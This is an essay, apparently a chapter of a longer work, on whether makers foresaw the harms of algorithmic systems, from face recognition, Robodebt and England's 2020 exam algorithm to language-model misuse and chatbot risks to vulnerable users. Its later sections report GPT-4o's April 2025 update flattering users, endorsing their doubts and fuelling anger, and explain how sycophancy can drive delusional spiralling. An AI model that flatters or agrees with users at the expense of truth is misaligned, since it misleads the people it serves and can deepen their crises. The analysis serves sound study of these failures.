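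Face recognition software, unlike software that guesses a person's sex, judges whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, scores how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs for NIST, the American government's standards institute. They found that the rate of false positives, in which the software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In one large set of photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were part of the cause.

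Developers had been warned that face recognition was less accurate for some groups than others. Researchers had known since 2003 that accuracy varied with age and sex, and since 2017 NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one matching software their results by group. Grother and colleagues concede that their own tests gave developers more reason to work on a different problem, failures to match two pictures of the same person. A few developers had nonetheless produced search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so the problem was not inherent in the technology.

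The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents vendors, replied that only four of 116 algorithms tested on American mugshots had false match rates above 1% for any group. But 1% is a lenient standard for a large database. A false match rate normally applies to each comparison, so at 1%, comparing one face with 1.6 million mugshots would produce about 16,000 false matches. Operators of large databases therefore need far stricter thresholds. NIST used a database of that size to test searches, and Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reports that false positives were more common for African American women, which creates a risk of false accusations.

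Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, was falsely accused of shoplifting in January 2020. Police had run a blurry security camera still of the shoplifter through face recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. The printout carried a warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked out Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The software's supplier told the New York Times that it did not formally measure accuracy or bias. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match, nearly all of them Black.

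These arrests are weaker evidence about the software than they seem. In many investigations police set the threshold to zero, so every search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even if the culprit isn't in the database. As Grother and colleagues point out, group differences in the algorithm's false positives then don't matter, and the outcome depends entirely on the person who reviews the list. Whoever wrote the warning on the printout anticipated that police might trust the match too much, but the warning did not stop them.

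### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the average with what the person had reported. Anyone who could not produce old payslips to explain a difference could receive a bill based on the average.

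Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The benefit is $550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. (The amounts are invented, but the real rules worked in much the same way.) With no income in those fortnights, the worker is entitled to the full $550. But the software divides the year's $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to

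550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $100

Averaging therefore produces a false overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, which adds up to a debt of $5,850 for somebody who owes nothing. The government often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to $6,435. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but people often claim unemployment benefit because their income has just stopped.

Officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, proposed the scheme in June 2014 without mentioning any legal barrier, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. That November, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Human Services sought legal advice three times in 2015 but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful. SBS reports that Catherine Holmes, who led the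 later public inquiry, concluded that one department had the advice and had not given it to the other.

The government began the scheme as a pilot in 2015 and then expanded it. Human Services had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, and by late 2016 it was sending as many as 20,000 letters a week. It also moved much of the checking from its own staff to the people who received the letters. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023) says that lawyers at Social Services were still seeking advice that would justify averaging in September 2017. The government unlawfully claimed $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about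 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court's 2021 settlement judgment in Prygodicz v Commonwealth.

Holmes reported in July 2023. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence and described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also criticised the penalties, which rested on officials' assumption that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report income. In a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, she wrote that the need for evidence of this "seems not to have crossed anyone's mind".

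The lawyers at Social Services had identified the central problem before launch, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme took it seriously enough. The government could also have discovered the false debts without a large trial. An official could have found the error in an afternoon by checking one seasonal worker's file with a calculator.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, had to find another way to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. It asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject.

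Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, and their grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Ofqual's algorithm therefore started with the grades a school's pupils had achieved in that subject in recent years, adjusted them for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in the order the teacher had ranked the pupils. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives an example of a school where 4 of 89 pupils had failed over three years. If a class of 30 had similar earlier results, the algorithm would predict about one failure and assign it to the pupil ranked last, whatever grade the teacher had proposed.

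Ofqual tested the method by predicting the 2019 grades and comparing them with the real ones.

| A-level subject | Candidates in the test | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

In mathematics alone, about 33,000 candidates would have received the wrong grade, and about 3,300 of them would have been at least two grades off. Ofqual argued that the error was comparable with that of ordinary exams, in which two examiners can mark the same answers differently. The comparison is reasonable, but the test behind these figures assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly, so the real error was probably larger.

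Small classes needed a special rule, because a few past results are a poor guide to the next pupil. Ofqual measured class size by the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number:

H = 1 ÷ (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of pupils this year and n₂ the number in the past data. If H was below 5, the algorithm used the teacher's grades. If H was above 15, it used only the ranking. Between 5 and 15, it combined the two, giving the teacher's grades a weight of (15 − H)/10. A class of 6 with 18 past pupils has an H of 9, so the teacher's grades would count for 60%.

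Pupils in small classes therefore benefited more when their teachers graded generously. Ofqual knew this and estimated that, if teachers were too generous to 30% of pupils, the rule would raise the share of grades at A or above by 0.89 percentage points overall, but the share of A*s in classical Greek by 12.8 points. It considered marking down larger classes to compensate but decided that this would be unfair to them. It modelled the effect by subject, but apparently not by type of school. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and in the final results their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points, compared with 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools.

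The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, had warned Ofqual in April and suggested that independent experts join its advisory group. Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row* reports that Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Ashby and Witherspoon, two of the society's leaders, understood that the agreement would stop the experts from commenting on the final model for years. Ofqual (2020) disputed this, saying anyone could comment once it had published the details, which it did on results day.

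A week before the results, the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020) repeated the society's concerns. Teachers' rankings were uncertain, especially in the middle of a class, and a school's results in subjects with few pupils could swing from year to year. The statement pointed out that these were "not views arrived at in hindsight". The society accepted that some adjustment was necessary, but wanted a public debate about the method before pupils received their grades.

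On 13 August pupils learned that the algorithm had lowered about 39% of the grades their teachers had proposed. After four days of protests the government and Ofqual gave way and let pupils receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

Many protesters believed that the algorithm had penalised poorer pupils. FE Week reports that the national statistics regulator later judged this belief a key cause of the anger. The evidence for the belief is mixed. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows similar grade reductions across social groups, but larger ones for better-off pupils at the top grades and for poorer pupils lower down. The analysis also does not cover able pupils at schools with poor past results, who could lose a deserved grade even if the averages for rich and poor pupils were the same.

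### What the makers had on paper

The table grades the people responsible for each system on the main harm it did.

| System | Named | Ranked | Measured | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Only abuse in general, by Microsoft's later account | Too low | No known estimate | Offline within a day |
| Face recognition | By researchers, from 2003 | Below overall accuracy | By NIST, from 2017 | By some developers before 2019 |
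| Robodebt | By government lawyers, in 2014 | Too low | No known estimate | After five years |
| Exam grades | By Ofqual and outside statisticians | Below keeping grades in line with earlier years | By Ofqual, before release | Only after protests |

The Australian and English governments had internal documents describing the problems with their systems before launch. Developers of face recognition had test results showing the problem from at least 2017. Only Microsoft may have had nothing specific in writing, though a public inquiry into Tay might have found a memo too. Robodebt's paper trail is unusually complete because Holmes had the power to demand documents.

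Wide use affected each system differently. It exposed Tay to attackers who had not taken part in the user studies. Face recognition searched larger databases, in which more strangers look alike, and some police officers treated a lead as proof. With Robodebt, wide use mainly multiplied an error already present in a single case, while removing the staff who might have caught it.

Ofqual could not run a trial, because every pupil needed a grade on the same day. But it had the teachers' grades and rankings by June. If it had published the method then, as the statisticians wanted, schools could have estimated how it would affect their own pupils and objected before universities began to act on the results.

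## How well did AI laboratories predict the misuse of language models?

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, told the public how people might misuse its language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version. A language model is software that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Over the next nine months OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, each larger than the last, and looked for misuse as it went. It called this a staged release, a term that now usually means opening one system to larger and larger groups and checking for harm at each step.

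### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Researchers at Cornell University had shown people the most readable of GPT-2's fake news stories. People found stories from a medium-sized version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two largest versions credible around 75% of the time, about as often as real New York Times articles.

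OpenAI also watched forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that governments and sophisticated criminals would be harder to spot.

The researchers' best forecast was about ease of use. Unskilled people could do little harm with GPT-2 as it stood, but the researchers expected somebody to build a public service that produced text on demand. They called this "a substantial threat" but could not say when it would arrive. OpenAI itself opened such a service in June 2020, seven months after the forecast, at first to selected developers.

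The alarm about GPT-2 itself seems to have been false. A precaution usually makes it hard to judge whether the harm would have occurred, but OpenAI ended this one in November 2019 by releasing the largest version to everybody. Six months later, its researchers had still seen no successful misuse on the forums they watched. The model was capable of some of the misuse they feared, but few people seem to have used it maliciously. In October 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to a government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people could not tell them from genuine ones. Weiss then withdrew them.

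*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) followed up on OpenAI's monitoring of forums for misuse of GPT-2. The paper introduced GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and lists its possible misuses as misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and made-up stories that trick people into revealing information. OpenAI's researchers judged that the threat from unskilled and moderately skilled people was "not immediate", partly because the models were unreliable. If a social media bot wrote coherent text 99% of the time, a person would still have to catch the other 1%.

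That reasoning applies much better to propaganda than to essays. A student needs only one essay and can read it before handing it in. Students also don't discuss their plans on forums about malware and fraud, where OpenAI was looking. The researchers had thought of cheating, but their method of judging how soon a threat would arrive was very unlikely to detect it.

### DeepMind's observed and anticipated risks

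DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had not yet released a large language model to the public when its researchers wrote *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They wanted to identify problems early enough to fix them and sorted the risks into six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage. A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), listed 21 risks. It labelled each one "observed" if there was evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated" if there was none yet but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention.

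Weidinger and colleagues classed disinformation as the only malicious use of language models already observed. They classed malware, scams and illegitimate surveillance as anticipated, and mentioned exam cheating in a single sentence under scams. They also reported that experts disagreed about cost, with some expecting that hiring people to write disinformation would remain cheaper than using language models.

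The label "observed" overstates the evidence for disinformation. Volunteers in a study had failed to tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by people, and a college student had made headlines by showing that GPT-3 could write convincing fake news. Both showed that a model could produce disinformation, but neither involved a real campaign, so the gap between disinformation and the other malicious uses was smaller than the labels suggest.

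### OpenAI checks its own forecast

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) compares the misuse the company had feared with the misuse it had seen. Few of the companies discussed so far had made such a comparison in public. The paper covers almost two years in which outside developers built products on GPT-3. Two of its eight authors had also worked on the GPT-2 report.

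OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring mainly to catch misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes computer code. It stopped hundreds of people and groups who tried to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were much wider than political disinformation and included advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI said it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had expected others to be rarer.

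The GPT-3 list of misuses included spam, so OpenAI had foreseen the kind of misuse that medical advertisements represent but ranked it wrongly. It seems not to have foreseen racist role-play. The GPT-2 report had listed games and chatbots among the model's benefits, and its analysis of misuse concentrated on people trying to deceive or harass others, which someone who enjoys a racist story in private is not doing. A similar problem surfaced in April 2021 in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Its makers added a filter after OpenAI discovered that some players were using the game to write sexual stories about children.

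OpenAI also based one of its safeguards on a wrong guess. It limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study of longer outputs, it found that the limit had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe instead that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger.

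OpenAI also admits in the review that it filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first saw the model as a research project. It says it also took longer to respond to kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

OpenAI did not publish how often each kind of misuse occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how far its expectations were off. Spammers are also easier to catch than propagandists, who try to hide. OpenAI also screened developers' intended uses, which may have kept political campaigns out. Its review of misuse is therefore good evidence that it underestimated medical spam and role-play, but weak evidence that political disinformation was rare.

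### GPT-4

A year later the ranking had changed little. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has twelve risk headings, including one each for disinformation, weapons and cybersecurity. Scams, spam and student cheating have no headings of their own, although phishing appears under cybersecurity. OpenAI had launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, more than three months before the report, and New York City's schools had already blocked it.

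OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4. They found that it could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. It could draft realistic phishing emails if it had background information about the target, but it was poor at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". That may explain some of the gaps in its predictions, though perhaps not the one about cheating, because the experts' fields included education.

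### The predictions and the outcomes

| Prediction | Date | Weight given | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 2019 | Very high | Many attempts at lower cost, but few reached large audiences |
| Spam | 2019 | One item in a list | Hit, and more prominent than OpenAI expected |
| Scams and phishing | 2019 | Listed, but no heading for GPT-4 | Hit |
| Student cheating | 2020 | One item in a list | Hit soon after ChatGPT's launch |
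| Malware and hacking | 2021 | High, though testers found GPT-4 weak | Modest help at first, then largely automated attacks in 2025 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2022, for image models | High at OpenAI, but outside the scope of the lists for language models | Hit |
| Election deepfakes | By January 2024 | High | Many fakes, with little sign that they changed results |
| Racist role-play | Not in the early misuse lists | None | Miss |

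Cheating is the clearest case of a harm that a laboratory identified and then neglected. In a survey of 1,041 British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, published in February 2025, 88% had used AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most of this use was not cheating, but 18% of the students had put AI-written text directly into their work. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written exam answers for 33 invented students at the University of Reading. Markers failed to flag 94% of these answers and, on average, gave the AI-written answers higher marks than those of real students.

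It is less clear whether students cheat more than before. Early Stanford surveys found that about as many American high school students admitted to cheating after ChatGPT's launch as before it, so some may have switched methods.

Solaiman and colleagues had correctly warned that text from larger models would be harder to detect. Their own detector recognised GPT-2's writing about 95% of the time. The detector OpenAI released for teachers in January 2023 recognised only 26% of AI-written text, and the company withdrew it within six months. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had also developed a hidden watermark that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. The company did not release it, partly because almost a third of the ChatGPT users it surveyed said they would use the product less if its text were watermarked. OpenAI said that people could get around the watermark and that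 it might stigmatise those who use AI to write in a second language.

Scammers have used language models much as the GPT-3 paper predicted, though translation mattered as much as persuasion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised to Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, a messaging app, where workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages demanding increasingly large payments. The scammers also used ChatGPT to draft daily reports that listed a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take at the end. Their messages suggest that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

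Experiments support the prediction too. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, who clicked on 54% of those that AI had researched and written automatically, 54% of those by human experts, and 12% of ordinary junk emails. The total harm is harder to establish. The FBI counted about $890 million in losses in 2025 from complaints that mentioned AI, roughly 4% of all reported internet crime losses. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the true share is probably higher.

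The laboratory's testers underestimated how well GPT-4 could hack once people built other software around it. Richard Fang and colleagues (2024) connected the model to software tools and gave it descriptions of 15 known security flaws. It exploited 13 of them, but only one when they withheld the descriptions.

Real attackers gained less at first, and the harm from hacking appeared only once models had improved. In one case OpenAI found that hackers were using ChatGPT to work faster and to help with languages, rather than to gain new abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work.

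### Sexual and political deepfakes

In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people), found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without the subject's consent. This evidence was available while AI laboratories were worrying mainly about fake news. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy and OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 both left out models that handle images.

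OpenAI had considered the risk with its image generator, DALL·E 2. When it introduced the model in 2022, it removed the most explicit pictures from the training data and tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. Other developers did not have to take these precautions. Stability AI, a British company, planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Anyone with a copy could then switch off the safety filter.

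By 2025, one in eight teenagers surveyed by Thorn, an American child safety organisation, knew somebody who had been the target of a fake nude image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse that year, up from 13 in 2024. In early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded X with sexualised edits of photographs of real women.

Political deepfakes did less damage in the 2024 elections than many people feared. OpenAI had named misleading deepfakes as a main concern before the elections, and in January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told them to skip the primary. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined 78 political uses of AI that Wired had collected from that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. People could have made content similar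 to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

Safeguards may have prevented some election misuse. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Many of these requests were presumably meant as jokes, so the figure is weak evidence of how many deceptive images the refusals prevented. Fakes have continued to appear since then. In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly, who went on to win easily, withdrawing from the race.

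### How far did AI propaganda reach?

OpenAI grades influence operations, covert attempts to sway public opinion, on a six-step scale. Category 2 can mean activity on several platforms that few real people pick up, and category 5 means celebrities have spread the message. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first detailed report, in May 2024, was rated above category 2.

Many later influence campaigns also did poorly. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts of Chinese origin that tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, and OpenAI found no sign that the campaign spread beyond its own activity. That August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed an elaborate fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, that had reached relatively small audiences.

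The operations that reached a wider audience tended to place articles in news outlets. A Chinese group had placed anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American media by early 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. But the operation's social media comments attracted few likes or replies.

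The Russian operation exposed at the same time ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. It also circulated forged documents, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Yet the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and much of the centre's published research appeared to be the staff's own work.

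### False alarm, prevention or delay?

Low reach could mean that the laboratories were wrong, that safeguards worked, or that the harm requires better models. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

If AI companies' safeguards had kept influence operations from reaching many people, operators who lost access to a model should have struggled. In February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also links an operation that Anthropic had caught to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A ban by one company therefore seems only to inconvenience a determined group. Social networks may have prevented more by deleting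 fake accounts before they gained followers. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar operations on networks with strict and lax enforcement.

Early models could already write convincing propaganda, which suggests that poor writing was not what held back the harm. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3's propaganda on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of those who read nothing agreed with a set of propaganda claims, compared with 47% of those who read real propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. The 2026 cases also suggest that writing quality is not what limits reach. OpenAI found that some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same AI-generated batch received almost none, and the popularity of the accounts probably explained much of the difference.

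Better models could still make propaganda more persuasive in conversation. In experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that talking with an AI changed political opinions more than reading a message it had written. Training a model specifically to persuade raised the effect by up to 51%. But a propagandist would first have to get people to talk to the chatbot.

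The evidence so far suggests that the laboratories were wrong to assume that more propaganda would reach more readers, at least for written posts. Their narrower prediction, that AI would make propaganda cheaper to produce, was right. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked website that began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them as persuasive as its earlier ones.

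This verdict is based on a small and biased sample. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on just over 40 networks of all kinds, including scammers and hackers. Even if every one had been an influence operation that failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7% by the 3/n rule. OpenAI also reports only operations that it catches and that use its own models. A group that runs a model on its own computers can avoid that scrutiny.

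## Did developers foresee the risk of chatbots to vulnerable users?

The misuse that AI laboratories listed in their early reports mostly involved people using a language model to harm others. A chatbot can also harm its user, for example by encouraging a delusion or a wish to die. Researchers had been writing about versions of this danger since the 1960s.

### Warnings from 1966 to 2024

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He noted how easily it created an illusion of understanding and added, "A certain danger lurks there." In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, soon asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He had not realised that such brief contact could cause "powerful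 delusional thinking in quite normal people". By this he meant that people believed a simple program understood them. He was warning about attachment and misplaced trust, not psychosis.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, came closer to anticipating the later cases. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, he suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis because the conversations seem so real and the technology is obscure enough to leave room for paranoia.

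Later cases pointed to a further cause, sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had documented it in 2023, finding that leading chatbots often gave up correct answers when users objected and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A company that trains its model on people's approval should therefore expect some flattery.

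In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, published by Google DeepMind in April 2024, Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and their co-authors warned that people might become emotionally dependent on an assistant, and that one built to satisfy their immediate wishes could damage their long-term wellbeing. The main parts of the mechanism had therefore been published a year before the best-known failure, though in separate work across psychiatry, ethics and machine learning.

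### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and published a safety document, the *GPT-4o System Card*, in August. Its section on emotional reliance reports that some early testers talked to the model as if they had bonded with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks looked harmless but wanted to know how such feelings might develop over time. It suggested that users might need less human company, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. It also expected a model that remembered personal details to encourage dependence.

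This warning was specific and sensible, but it focused on the new voice feature and did not mention delusions or suicide. OpenAI also ranked the risk low. Its rules would have held back a model that scored "high" on hacking, weapons such as biological ones, persuasion or autonomous action, but emotional reliance did not fall under any of these four categories. To measure how persuasive the voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 Americans about politics and followed up a week later. It published no measurement of emotional reliance but promised to study it further.

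OpenAI kept that promise by running a four-week trial of 981 people with the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but heavier use may not have been the cause, because participants chose how much to use it and the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show how people would have felt without one.

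### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, about a month after the trial came out, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in unusual detail how this had happened.

In one stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several measures, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

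The update then did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour and in an A/B test, in which the company gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several were worried about its tone. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no release test for it, so the testers had no figures to support their concerns. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

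OpenAI trusted the users who had liked the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had clearly taken the first of the four steps, since it had written in its guidelines that the model should not be sycophantic. But it had not measured the risk, so it had only a vague unease to weigh against good numbers. OpenAI said in its defence that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so much for "deeply personal advice". That explains why the company was slow to prioritise the risk, but it had already raised emotional reliance in its own system card eight months earlier.

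OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of the problem becoming public, much faster than Facebook acted on its 2018 ranking change. But some users were deeply attached to that earlier version too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

### Why a short A/B test favours flattery

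An A/B test measures people's immediate reactions, and people like agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them, and others in which people became less willing to repair a quarrel. Yet the participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those chatbots again.

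Suppose a company tests a more agreeable model on 10,000 people for a week, and the share of replies with a thumbs-up rises from 70% to 74%. Suppose also that the new model pushes one extra user in 10,000 into a mental health crisis over six months. (These figures are invented.) The test would clearly show the improvement in ratings, but the company should expect only one extra crisis in the test group over six months, and there would almost certainly be none in the first week. If it then releases the model to 500 million people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week at the time, it should expect 50,000 extra crises over six months.

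A person in crisis may even improve the test result, because someone who talks to a chatbot all night and approves of every answer looks like a satisfied user. YouTube made a similar mistake in 2012, when it treated longer viewing time as a sign that viewers were happier. OpenAI also used the thumbs-up button both to train the update and to judge it, and a model trained to earn approval will naturally do well on a test that counts approval.

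Repetition makes the harm even harder to see. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that they have discovered a new law of physics, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if they are right. Each agreement doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 99. After seven agreements the person is 56% sure, and after fourteen, 99.4% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, the person has learned nothing. A tester who read any one of the fourteen replies might see only generous encouragement.

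*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates chatbot users who weigh evidence perfectly. The more sycophantic the chatbot, the more often these users became over 99% certain of something false. The simulation cannot measure how often this happens to real people, but it shows that a user does not have to be foolish or ill to be misled.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

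In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many of them showed signs of serious distress (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
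| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some users twice. The estimates are also rough, because software that looks for something rare makes many mistakes. If 0.02% of users were psychotic or manic, and the software wrongly flagged 0.05% of the rest, an uncorrected count would be 0.07%, and five in seven of the people flagged would be false positives. The software will also miss people who hide their symptoms.

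Even exact figures would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In American government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and more than 1% say they made a plan. Any service with 800 million users will have many such people, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

The estimates do show how often ChatGPT has to respond well to somebody in serious trouble, and OpenAI had more control over that.

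### The tests that OpenAI added

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. In August 2025, it reported in the GPT-5 system card that sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users than with the latest GPT-4o.

In October OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model by the share of acceptable answers.

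| Test | Version of 15 August 2025 | Version of 3 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
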